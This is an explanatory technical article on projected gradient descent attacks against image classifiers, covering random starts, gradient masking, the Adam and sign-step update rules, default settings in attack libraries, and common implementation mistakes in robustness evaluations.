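# Projected gradient descent with random starts as an adversarial attack, and whether random starts guard against gradient masking

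## What is the attack trying to find, and what is gradient masking?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method for checking whether a small change to an input can make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers apply it mostly to image classifiers, which take an image's pixel values and return a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. PGD uses gradients to search for a change to the image that changes this answer but not the image's content. Many implementations start the search at a random point near the original image instead of at the image itself, partly because the gradients right around the original can be misleading. If they cause the search to fail, the network looks more robust than it is.

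An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made hardly visible changes to photographs that the image classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly, and AlexNet then labelled them all "ostrich". They also compared such changes with Gaussian noise on handwritten digits, using pixel values from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the digit classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random sampling around an image is therefore a very poor way to find adversarial examples, and an attacker needs some way to tell which direction to change the image in.

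Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such tiny changes matter. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so with $\epsilon = 8/255$ the score rises by about $96m$. If each input instead moves up or down at random by the same $\epsilon$, and the weights are similar in size, most of the changes cancel and the score typically shifts by about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which is less than $2m$.

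### The permitted changes and the loss

A robustness claim needs a *threat model*, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the usual setting for PGD, the attacker wants the network to give any wrong label and has full access to its architecture and weights (*white-box* access). The attacker may add a perturbation $\delta$ to the image $x$, provided no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. This limit is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate. The perturbations within the limit form the *l-infinity ball* of radius $\epsilon$. In colour images, the limit applies to each colour value separately.

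A common choice is $\epsilon = 8/255$, or about 0.031, for pixel values between 0 and 1. This is eight of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, and some papers write it as $\epsilon = 8$. The attacked input $x+\delta$ must also remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is highly limited and a poor match for real attackers, who have no reason to stay within a per-pixel limit. They defend it as a well-defined test that a model should at least pass, because a network that fails against small l-infinity perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

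Next the attacker needs something to maximise. Misclassification itself will not do, because it is either 0 or 1 and flat almost everywhere, so its gradient gives no direction. Attacks therefore climb a *surrogate loss*, a differentiable quantity that tends to rise as the network gets closer to a mistake. Call the raw class scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ the *logits*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For an image whose true class is $y$, two common losses are

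$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{j \ne y} z_j - z_y .$$

The first is *cross-entropy*, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. The second is the *margin loss*, the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. With either one, the attack is a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

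The margin loss is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input. Cross-entropy has no such threshold. With ten classes, a network can be right when it gives the true class a probability of 0.2 and wrong when it gives it 0.45. Cross-entropy also flattens out when the network is confident in the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the true-class logit is $p_y - 1$, which is only $-10^{-6}$ at $p_y = 0.999999$, while the derivative of the margin loss stays at $-1$.

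Some evidence suggests that logits are easier for an attack to optimize than probabilities. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) moved in a straight line from an image to an adversarial example and found that the target class's logit changed almost linearly along the way (with a correlation above 0.9 on 1,000 test images from each of two datasets). The corresponding probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start.

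### From one gradient step to PGD

The simplest attack takes a single step. Close to $x$, the loss is roughly linear, $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x)$, and the best perturbation for a linear function in an l-infinity ball pushes every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

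$$\delta = \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

It costs one backward pass through the network. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a step with $\epsilon = 0.25$ gave a linear softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a small neural network 89.4%. (That budget is far larger than 8/255. MNIST images are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read the altered digits.)

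FGSM gives the exact optimum for a two-class linear model. For a deep network it is an approximation based on the gradient at one point, and the gradient can change over the length of the step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result so that no pixel differed from its original value by more than $\epsilon$. They changed each pixel by 1 per step on the 0–255 scale and, for $\epsilon = 8$, took ten steps, enough to reach the edge of the ball. Their search began at the unmodified image.

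Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised the repeated step as a case of projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation under constraints. With $t$ counting steps and $\alpha$ the step size, the basic update is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_t + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+\delta_t, y))\big).$$

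Here $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the perturbation to the permitted set. For an l-infinity ball, the projection clips each coordinate of the perturbation to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, and clips the resulting pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. The visible difference from the earlier method is the starting point $\delta_0$, which Mądry and colleagues drew uniformly at random from the ball.

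Despite its name, this attack moves uphill on the loss. Mądry and colleagues describe it as descent on the negative of the loss. Others flip the sign of the loss itself. For example, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, minimise a margin, the true-class logit minus the highest wrong-class logit. (Their printed update adds the gradient, which would increase the margin; they evidently mean to subtract it.) When the attack is described as maximising the loss, it can get stuck at a *poor local maximum*, a point with no higher loss nearby although a higher loss exists elsewhere in the ball. Papers that minimise the margin call the same thing a poor local minimum.

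### What a failed attack shows

When PGD succeeds, it produces a perturbation within the budget, and anyone can confirm the result by feeding the altered image to the network and seeing the wrong label. When PGD fails, either the ball contains no adversarial example or the search missed one, and the failure alone does not show which. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this as an asymmetry between attacker and defender, because the attacker needs only one method that works, while the defender has to show that no method can.

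Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, put the point in terms of risk. Let $\ell$ be 1 when the network misclassifies an input and 0 otherwise. The *adversarial risk* is the average, over images from the data distribution, of the worst case in each ball:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Computing that maximum exactly is usually intractable for a large network. An evaluation substitutes the perturbation $\delta_f$ that some particular attack $f$ returns, and measures

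$$\hat{R}_f = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+\delta_f, y)\big].$$

Since $\delta_f$ is one member of the ball, its loss cannot exceed the maximum, so $\hat{R}_f \le R$ for any attack. Papers report *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack, which is $1 - \hat{R}_f$. This is an upper bound on the share of inputs that the network would classify correctly under every permitted perturbation. A high robust accuracy can result from either a weak attack or a robust network.

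Testing on more images does not reduce this bias, because the attack can miss in the same way on every one of them. By contrast, ordinary test error on a held-out sample is an unbiased estimate, and more images make it more precise. Proofs of robustness would bound the accuracy from below, but Carlini and Wagner note that they are much harder to carry out in practice than attacks.

Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the two risks, $R - \hat{R}_f$, the model's *obscurity* to the attack $f$. A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that $f$ fails to find. The true risk is unknown, so nobody can compute obscurity exactly, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on a model's obscurity to a weaker one.

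In their experiments the gap was sometimes very large. One defence placed a denoising network in front of an ImageNet classifier. Its designers had tested it by building perturbations against the classifier alone and then passing the perturbed images through the denoiser, and a replication of that test gave 75% accuracy. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, with a budget of 2 out of 255, accuracy fell to 0%, so the defence had an obscurity of 75 percentage points to the first attack and none to PGD. They also attacked a network trained with adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples generated during training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, they could not push its accuracy noticeably below the 47% that a gradient-based attack had already reached. That agreement is encouraging, though 47% is still only an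 upper bound on the network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

PGD is not always the stronger attack. A defence called PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean up each image before classifying it, and the cleaning involves so many steps that gradients vanish when propagated back through it. It kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against FGSM perturbations transferred from the undefended network. Uesato and colleagues reduced that to about 10% with SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an attack that needs no gradients from the model and instead estimates them from finite differences in random directions. They were able to test only 100 images, so the exact figure is rough, but a 65-point drop is too large to be a sampling accident and shows that there were adversarial examples the FGSM perturbations had missed.

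### Gradient masking

PixelDefend is a case of *gradient masking*, in which a model's gradients are a poor guide to adversarial examples that still exist. The term goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), which used it for defences that build a model without useful gradients. The paper's example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the most similar training image. This classifier has no gradient to follow, yet adversarial examples made for a smoothed version often fool the original.

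Papernot and colleagues also showed that masking can occur in a neural network that has gradients. They trained a digit classifier on FGSM examples with $\epsilon = 0.15$ and attacked it with $\epsilon = 0.3$. FGSM using the network's own gradients succeeded on about 10% of inputs, while FGSM examples made on a substitute network, trained only to imitate the first network's labels, succeeded on about 39%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without, so the network's own gradients were misleading or uninformative. They concluded that defences of this type smooth the model and shrink its gradients in small neighbourhoods around the training data, but leave it vulnerable farther out.

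Gradient masking can be unintentional. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), a critique of a robustness score named CLEVER, counts gradients that are too small, too noisy or wrongly directed as masking, whether or not the defender knows about them. Most importantly for evaluation, Carlini and colleagues add that masking can make a gradient-based attack fail without removing any adversarial perturbations from the ball.

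Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, *obfuscated gradients*, for defences built in a way that guarantees masking, rather than networks that learn it in training. Such gradients may be missing or incorrect ("shattered"), vary with randomness in the defence ("stochastic"), or vanish or explode over a very deep computation. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which had been presented as robust to white-box attacks without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and attacks designed to overcome them defeated six completely and one partially.

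Starting the search from a different point is a much easier remedy than designing a new attack for each defence. Carlini and Wagner had already run gradient descent from several random points near the original image because a greedy search can get stuck. Uesato and colleagues link the practice to masking. They run PGD with the Adam optimiser and begin at a random perturbation within the ball "in case of poor local minima along the data manifold due to gradient masking". The data manifold is the region of pixel space where natural images lie, so they are concerned with the area immediately around the original input. All their optimisation-based attacks use a random start and they report no run without one, so their results do not separate its effect from those of the loss, the optimiser or the number of steps.

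## How is the attack run with Adam and a random start?

Uesato and colleagues replace the sign of the gradient in the basic PGD update with an update from Adam, an optimiser that Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014 for training neural networks. Adam keeps two running averages for every pixel. The *first moment* averages recent gradients, which smooths the update. The *second moment* averages squared gradients, and its square root measures how large the gradients at that pixel typically are. Adam divides the first moment by this square root, so the value of a pixel with small but steady gradients changes about as fast as that of a pixel with large ones.

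### The algorithm

The version below puts this update inside the outer loop from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019), a guide to PGD from DeepMind. Each pass through the outer loop is a *restart*, a complete run of the attack from a fresh random start. The attacker chooses the radius $\epsilon$, the step size $\alpha$, the number of steps $K$ and the number of restarts $R$. Adam's usual decay rates are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, and a tiny constant $\eta = 10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero. The margin loss $L$ is positive when the network misclassifies the input. The arithmetic in steps 6 to 8 applies to each pixel separately.

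1. Set the best margin so far to $b = L(x, y)$ and the best perturbation so far to zero.
2. Begin a restart. Set $m = 0$, $v = 0$ and $t = 0$.
3. Draw every coordinate of $\delta$ independently and uniformly from $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$.
4. Clip $x+\delta$ to the valid pixel range $[0,1]$, and set $\delta$ to the clipped image minus $x$.
5. Add 1 to $t$. Compute the margin loss $L(x+\delta, y)$ and its gradient $g$ with respect to $\delta$.
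6. Update the two moments: $m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g$ and $v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$.
7. Correct their bias: $\hat m = m/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat v = v/(1-\beta_2^t)$.
8. Take a step uphill: $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\hat m / (\sqrt{\hat v} + \eta)$.
9. Clip every coordinate of $\delta$ to $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$.
10. Clip $x+\delta$ to $[0,1]$ again, and adjust $\delta$ to match.
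11. Test the new image. If its margin exceeds $b$, store the margin and the perturbation.
12. Go back to step 5 until $t = K$.
13. Go back to step 2 until all $R$ restarts are finished. The input counts as broken if $b > 0$.

Step 7 is there because both averages begin at zero and are therefore too small at first. After one gradient, $m$ is only $0.1g$ and $v$ is only $0.001g^2$. Without the correction the first move would be $0.1/\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3.2$ times the intended step size. With it, $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$, so each pixel moves by $\alpha g/|g|$, which is simply $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. The first Adam step of every restart is therefore an ordinary sign step, and the two methods separate only from the second step on. (Whether that makes the attack stronger is a question for the next section.)

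The test in step 11 adds almost no computation, because the next pass through step 5 has to run the network on the same image. A run of $K$ steps needs $K$ forward and backward passes plus a final forward pass, and $R$ restarts multiply that by $R$. Gowal and colleagues point out that if only misclassification matters, the attack can stop working on an image once the network misclassifies it. On a network with weak robustness, this saves most of the computation, since later restarts run only on the images for which the attack has not yet succeeded.

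Uesato and colleagues sampled starting points from the l-infinity ball and projected them onto their pixel range, 0 to 255. They ran each attack for at most 100 iterations, on 1,000 randomly chosen test images in most experiments, and stopped once the network misclassified the image by a margin of 5. Many attacks finished in fewer than ten iterations. The paper doesn't give the number of restarts, and its hyperparameter table covers only SPSA, so anyone reproducing the PGD attack has to find a step size elsewhere or tune one.

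A margin of 5 is more than the attack needs to succeed. It means that the highest wrong-class logit exceeds the true-class logit by 5, which makes the wrong class $e^5 \approx 148$ times as probable as the true one. An image that ends its 100 iterations with a margin of 0.5 still counts as misclassified. The paper doesn't explain why it uses a larger margin, but it has practical benefits. Image files store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding the attacked pixels can undo a misclassification with a small margin. A larger margin also helps against a defence that randomises its input, because an image that is barely misclassified on one pass may be classified correctly on the next.

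### Why projection is just clipping

Gowal and colleagues define projection as finding the permitted point nearest to the current one in ordinary Euclidean distance. For most sets this is an optimisation problem in its own right. For the l-infinity ball it is easy, because the constraint applies to each pixel separately. Pixel $i$ must satisfy both $-\epsilon \le \delta_i \le \epsilon$ and $0 \le x_i + \delta_i \le 1$, so its permitted perturbations form an interval from $\max(-\epsilon, -x_i)$ to $\min(\epsilon, 1-x_i)$. The projection of $\delta$ is the $\delta'$ that solves

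$$\min_{\delta'} \sum_i (\delta'_i - \delta_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max(-\epsilon,-x_i) \le \delta'_i \le \min(\epsilon, 1-x_i) \ \text{ for every } i .$$

Each term of the sum and each constraint involves only one pixel, so we can minimise each term independently. Clipping does this by leaving $\delta_i$ unchanged if it is inside its interval and otherwise moving it to the nearest end. In *Torchattacks*, a description of a PyTorch attack library, Kim (2020) writes the clip to the ball as $\min(\max(x', x-\epsilon), x+\epsilon)$, where $x'$ is the attacked image.

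Steps 9 and 10 can come in either order. The original pixel value lies in both intervals, so they overlap, and clipping to one and then the other always gives the nearest point in the overlap. This does not hold for a limit on Euclidean length. A perturbation that is too long must be scaled down by the same factor in every pixel, and then clipping to the pixel range no longer always gives the nearest point.

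(The SPSA pseudocode in Uesato and colleagues has a slip in its projection line. The printed formula minimises the distance between the updated image and the original image $x_0$. That distance is the same whichever permitted point one picks, so the formula does not single out any point. The distance to minimise is the one between the updated image and the permitted point.)

Clipping also makes the start not quite uniform over the permitted images. If a pixel has value 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.03$, one third of the draws would push it below 0, and clipping sets all of those to exactly 0. For a black pixel, half the draws are clipped to 0. On handwritten digits, where most of the image is black, about half of the background pixels therefore start at their original value, and the random start mostly brightens the rest.

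### Two iterations by hand

Three pixels are enough to show every operation. Let $x = (0.50, 0.01, 0.99)$, $\epsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, and suppose the network returns the gradients in the table.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Permitted values | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0 to 0.04 | 0.96 to 1 |
| Random draw of $\delta$ | +0.020 | −0.025 | +0.015 |
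| Start before clipping | 0.520 | −0.015 | 1.005 |
| Start after clipping | 0.520 | 0 | 1 |
| First gradient | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| After the first step | 0.540 | 0.020 | 0.980 |
| After clipping | 0.530 | 0.020 | 0.980 |
| Second gradient | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| After the second step | 0.5486 | 0.040 | 0.9747 |
| After clipping | 0.530 | 0.040 | 0.9747 |

All three draws are within 0.03 of the original, but pixels 2 and 3 fall outside the valid range, so clipping sets them to 0 and 1. In the first iteration each pixel moves by 0.02, whatever the size of its gradient. This takes pixel 1 to 0.54, which is valid but 0.04 from the original, so clipping reduces it to 0.53.

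In the second iteration, the corrected moments combine the two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$:

$$\hat m = \frac{0.09\,g_1 + 0.1\,g_2}{0.19}, \qquad \hat v = \frac{0.000999\,g_1^2 + 0.001\,g_2^2}{0.001999} .$$

For pixel 2 the gradients are equal, so $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v} = 1$ and the pixel moves by the full 0.02, to the edge of its range. For pixel 1 the gradient has halved, so the ratio is $0.589/0.632 \approx 0.93$. The pixel would move by 0.0186, but it is already at its limit and clipping cancels the move.

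Pixel 3's gradient has changed sign, so a step along the latest gradient would make the pixel brighter. But the earlier gradient was twice as large, so $\hat m$ is still negative, at $-0.042$. With $\sqrt{\hat v} = 0.158$, the pixel moves by $0.02 \times (-0.27) = -0.0053$ and gets slightly darker. Adam can thus move a pixel against its current gradient for a while, and the loss may not rise at every step. This is one reason the algorithm stores the best point it has seen.

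### How far a pixel has to travel

An attack that starts at the original image never has to move a pixel by more than $\epsilon$. A random start can put the pixel at $-\epsilon$ when the most damaging value is $+\epsilon$, and then it has to cross the whole ball. With sign steps of size $\alpha$, every pixel can reach every permitted value only if

$$K\alpha \ge 2\epsilon .$$

In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) ran PGD for 40 steps. They used a step size of $\epsilon/40$ when starting from the original image and doubled it to $2\epsilon/40$ for random starts "in order to allow all pixels to reach all possible values".

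Suppose a pixel's gradient never changes sign and the pixel travels a total of $K\alpha = c\,\epsilon$, with $c$ between 0 and 2. From a uniform start, it reaches the edge it is moving toward with probability $c/2$, and on average it ends $\epsilon(2-c)^2/4$ short of that edge. If Sharma and Chen had kept their step of $\epsilon/40$ with a random start, half of such pixels would have stopped before the edge, and the average shortfall would have been $\epsilon/4$.

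The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is a less clear-cut case. According to Sharma and Chen, the PGD setting for this network was 40 steps of 0.01 with $\epsilon = 0.3$, so a pixel can travel 0.4, while the full width of the ball is 0.6. That is enough for black pixels, which can only take values from 0 to 0.3, and for white ones, which can only take values from 0.7 to 1. Only grey pixels with original values between 0.1 and 0.9 can fall short, and in a handwritten digit these are mostly found along the edges of the strokes. If every pixel had the full width to cross, a third of them could not reach the edge they need. The same ratio of step size to $\epsilon$ is therefore a worse choice for photographs, where most pixels are neither black nor white and, with $\epsilon = 8/255$, nearly all have the full width of $2\epsilon$ to cross.

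For Adam the condition is only a guide. A pixel with a constant gradient moves by $\alpha$ each time, as pixel 2 did, but one whose gradient keeps changing sign moves much less, so it is safer to allow well over $2\epsilon$. Gowal and colleagues allow far more. They usually begin tuning with Adam, the margin loss and a step size of 0.1, which they cut tenfold halfway through the run and again three quarters of the way through. At $\epsilon = 8/255$ the ball is about 0.063 wide, so the first step sends every pixel with a usable gradient to one end of its permitted range, wherever it began. The random start then affects the search only through the signs of the gradients at the starting point. Gowal and colleagues warn that these values need tuning for each model and dataset, and they suggest tuning with a single restart before using the remaining computation for more restarts.

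### What libraries do by default

Few evaluators write the attack from scratch, so the defaults of the common libraries matter. Torchattacks starts PGD at a uniformly random point, takes sign steps on the cross-entropy loss and runs once. Its ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255, enough to cross a ball of radius 8/255. The usage example in the same source file keeps the ten steps and the random start but sets the step size to 1/255, so the attack can travel only 10/255, less than the 16/255 needed to cross the ball. The example call in Kim turns the random start off and takes two steps of 4/255, which is exactly enough to reach the edge from the original image but would be far too little from a random point.

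Foolbox also uses a random start by default, with 40 steps of $\epsilon/30$. Its documentation derives that ratio from 0.01/0.3, the MNIST setting, but the default applies to any dataset. Each pixel can move at most $1.33\epsilon$ in total, but the range it can start in is $2\epsilon$ wide, unless the limits on pixel values narrow it. Among pixels with the full range, a third start too far from the edge they are heading for to reach it, and the average shortfall across all of them is $\epsilon/9$. Against a linear model, an attack on such pixels would achieve only about 89% of the greatest possible change in the score, while the same 40 steps from the original image would achieve all of it. A random start can therefore make an attack weaker if nobody adjusts the step size. Foolbox's separate basic iterative attack, which starts at the original image by default, takes ten steps of $0.2\epsilon$,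 enough to cross the whole ball.

Some other libraries leave the random start off. The PGD class in SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd* starts at the original image unless the user asks otherwise. By default it runs Foolbox's attack and passes this setting along, so the same attack starts at a random point when a user calls it directly and at the original image when a user calls it through SecML-Torch. Captum, a library for interpreting PyTorch models, also leaves the random start off and builds its PGD from FGSM steps. The older TensorFlow version of CleverHans, by contrast, starts from a uniformly random point in the ball.

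| Library | Random start | Update rule | Steps | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torchattacks | on | sign of the gradient | 10 of 2/255, for $\epsilon = 8/255$ | 1 |
| Foolbox | on | no choice of optimiser in its PGD class | 40 of $\epsilon/30$ | 1 |
| SecML-Torch | off | Foolbox's; sign of the gradient in its own version | user chooses | 1 |
| Captum | off | FGSM steps | user chooses | 1 |

None of these defaults matches the algorithm above. If a paper reports "PGD from Foolbox" or "PGD from Torchattacks" without further detail, its experiments most likely used a single random start without Adam. Users can get closer by configuring the modular attack in SecML-Torch's `secmlt.adv.evasion` package, which accepts any PyTorch optimiser, including Adam, and a choice of loss and initialiser. SecML-Torch can also call Adversarial Library, whose PGD has a setting for the number of restarts (1 by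 default).

SecML-Torch's tutorial *Restarts and Ensembles* shows how to add restarts by hand. It runs PGD three times on 20 CIFAR-10 images with $\epsilon = 4/255$ and combines the results for each image. The network classifies 95% of the clean images correctly but 0% after the first run, so the other two runs cannot lower its accuracy further. The tutorial describes the network as robust, but the code loads a pretrained ResNet-20 that shows no sign of robustness. The tutorial is useful as a code template but gives no evidence of what restarts add. The number of restarts an evaluation needs depends on the model, and a later section covers the measurements.

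### Mistakes that weaken the attack

A PGD attack with a bug usually still runs and still makes the model misclassify some images. The evaluator sees a robust accuracy that is plausible but too high.

It is easy to keep only the last point by mistake, because a simple loop does this. The PGD code in Torchattacks returns the image from its final step without checking whether an earlier one was better. If the search finds a misclassified image at step 6 but is back in the correct class when it ends at step 10, the evaluator records a failed attack. ARES, another attack library, sets up variables in its loop for the best loss and the best image so far.

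Choosing the best restart also needs care when the loss is cross-entropy, because no single value of it separates misclassified images from correctly classified ones. Suppose one restart ends with the image misclassified and the true class at a probability of 0.45, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.80. Another ends with the image correctly classified and the true class at 0.2, which gives 1.61. Choosing the image with the higher loss then discards the successful attack. SecML-Torch's tutorial uses cross-entropy this way in its final selection. An implementation should select by the margin loss, or prefer any misclassified image to any correctly classified one.

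Restarts bring a mistake of their own, which is to average accuracy over the runs. Suppose that each of two restarts breaks 60 of 100 images and that 50 of these are the same. Each run leaves 40% accuracy, and so does the average. But together they have broken 70 different images, so the robust accuracy is at most 30%. Writing $c_{i,r}$ as 1 if image $i$ survives restart $r$ and 0 otherwise, the correct figure for $N$ images is

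$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_r c_{i,r} .$$

The minimum belongs inside the sum. Reporting the single run with the lowest accuracy puts it outside, and in this example still gives 40%.

Reusing Adam's state from one restart to the next makes the runs less independent, even though each starts at a random point. Gowal and colleagues reinitialise the optimiser at every restart. If an implementation keeps the old state instead, the first update of the new run uses a first moment that weights the old average at 90% and the new gradient at 10%. If a pixel's gradient was constant throughout the previous run and now has the same size but the opposite sign, the pixel keeps moving in its old direction for six steps and reverses on the seventh. The second moment decays much more slowly. If the previous run's gradients were 100 times larger than the new ones, then once the old momentum has faded,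 the pixel moves at only one or two hundredths of its normal speed for 100 steps or more.

Using the wrong pixel scale weakens the attack. Many networks expect *normalised* inputs, which are computed by subtracting the average colour value and dividing by the standard deviation. For CIFAR-10 the standard deviation is about 0.2, so an attacker who applies $\epsilon = 8/255$ to the normalised values allows a change of only about 1.6/255 in the image. This is a fifth of the intended budget, and the model will look much more robust than it is. Kim therefore advises keeping images between 0 and 1 and making normalisation a layer of the model.

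A missing clip has the opposite effect, because perturbations outside the permitted set cause misclassifications that a legitimate attack might not. The evaluator can easily catch this error by checking that every pixel in the final images is between 0 and 1 and within $\epsilon$ of its original value, then running the network on those images again.

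## Does Adam make the attack stronger than sign steps?

Adam is a safer choice than the raw gradient, but its advantage over sign steps is uncertain and probably small on most networks. The researchers who recommend Adam for PGD describe their experience with it but don't report an experiment that changes only the optimiser. The effect of each update rule on a single pixel is easier to establish because it follows from the formulas.

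### Small gradients

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at one pixel. A raw-gradient update moves the pixel by $\alpha g$ and a sign update moves it by $\alpha \operatorname{sign}(g)$. Adam's first step, as noted earlier, is a sign step apart from the effect of the stabilising constant $\eta$. The exact change to the pixel is

$$\alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\eta} = \alpha\,\frac{g}{|g|+\eta}.$$

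With the usual $\eta = 10^{-8}$, the constant matters only when the gradient is extremely small.

| Gradient $g$ | Raw step | Sign step | First Adam step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | $0.001\,\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | $0.99999\,\alpha$ |
| $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-8}\,\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | $0.5\,\alpha$ |
| $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-12}\,\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | $0.0001\,\alpha$ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both Adam and sign steps therefore keep changing the pixels when the gradient is too small for a raw update to make progress. Adam's steps shrink as the gradient approaches $\eta$, and far below $\eta$ they barely change the pixel. Sign steps keep their full size however small the gradient gets, although the sign of such a tiny gradient may reflect little more than rounding error.

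Neither Adam nor sign steps help once the gradient underflows, meaning it is too small for the number format and becomes exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic this happens below about $10^{-45}$. In 16-bit arithmetic the smallest positive number is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so a gradient of $10^{-8}$ rounds to zero before it reaches the optimiser.

Code commonly averages the loss over a batch of $B$ images, which can push gradients toward this range because it divides each image's gradient by $B$. A gradient of $10^{-6}$ gives a first Adam step of $0.99\alpha$, but averaging over a batch of 256 shrinks the gradient to $3.9 \times 10^{-9}$ and the step to $0.28\alpha$. Sign steps stay the same unless the division causes an underflow. Summing the loss over the batch avoids the problem, since each image's loss depends only on its own perturbation.

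A larger step size can make the raw gradient update work only if gradients are similar in size across pixels and images. Suppose $\alpha = 1{,}000$. A pixel with a gradient of $10^{-4}$ moves by 0.1 in one step, which is more than the full width of a ball with $\epsilon = 8/255$. On an image where the network is more confident, the gradient might be $10^{-7}$, and seven steps would move the pixel by about 2% of $\epsilon$.

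*Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared raw gradient steps with sign steps, tuning the step size separately for each. The search covered $0.2\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$ for sign steps and 1 to more than 30,000 for raw steps, because gradients with respect to the input are small. Both attacks ran for seven steps at $\epsilon = 8/255$ on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Sign steps reduced its accuracy to 43.19% and raw steps to 44.54%. At the end of the sign attack, 86.9% of pixels were at the edge of the ball, compared with 59.1% in the raw attack, where many pixels had barely moved from their starting value.

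The sign version also started from a random point, while the raw version started from the original image. This difference can't explain the gap, because neither result changed by more than 0.2 percentage points when Yang and colleagues swapped the starting points.

Sign steps gave lower robust accuracy than raw gradient steps in 15 of 19 combinations of network and budget. Their largest advantage was 4.9 points, compared with 0.4 for raw gradients. This is good evidence for preferring sign steps in a short attack, but it does not show that the size of the gradient is useless. Yang and colleagues also tried a third version that used raw gradients, and it matched or beat sign steps in all 19 cases. It let a hidden copy of the perturbation grow beyond the ball and clipped it only when computing the gradient or returning the final image.

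Clipping after every step is therefore one reason raw updates are weak. A pixel that has been pushed hard against the edge for five steps ends up in the same place as one that has just reached it, and a small gradient in the other direction can pull either away. The hidden copy preserves the difference. On the first network, the attack using this copy left only 70.6% of pixels at the edge yet broke slightly more images than sign steps did, so the share of pixels at the edge doesn't fully explain an attack's strength. Its advantage over sign steps shrank as the attacks ran longer.

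### What Adam's running averages change

Sign steps and Adam are closely related. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that a sign step is a gradient step in which each coordinate of the current gradient is divided by the absolute value of that coordinate. Dividing by the root mean square of all gradients so far instead gives AdaGrad, an older optimiser. Adam gives recent gradients more weight in the divisor, and it divides an average of gradients rather than the current one. From the second step on, its updates therefore depend on the points the attack has already visited, while a sign step depends only on the current point.

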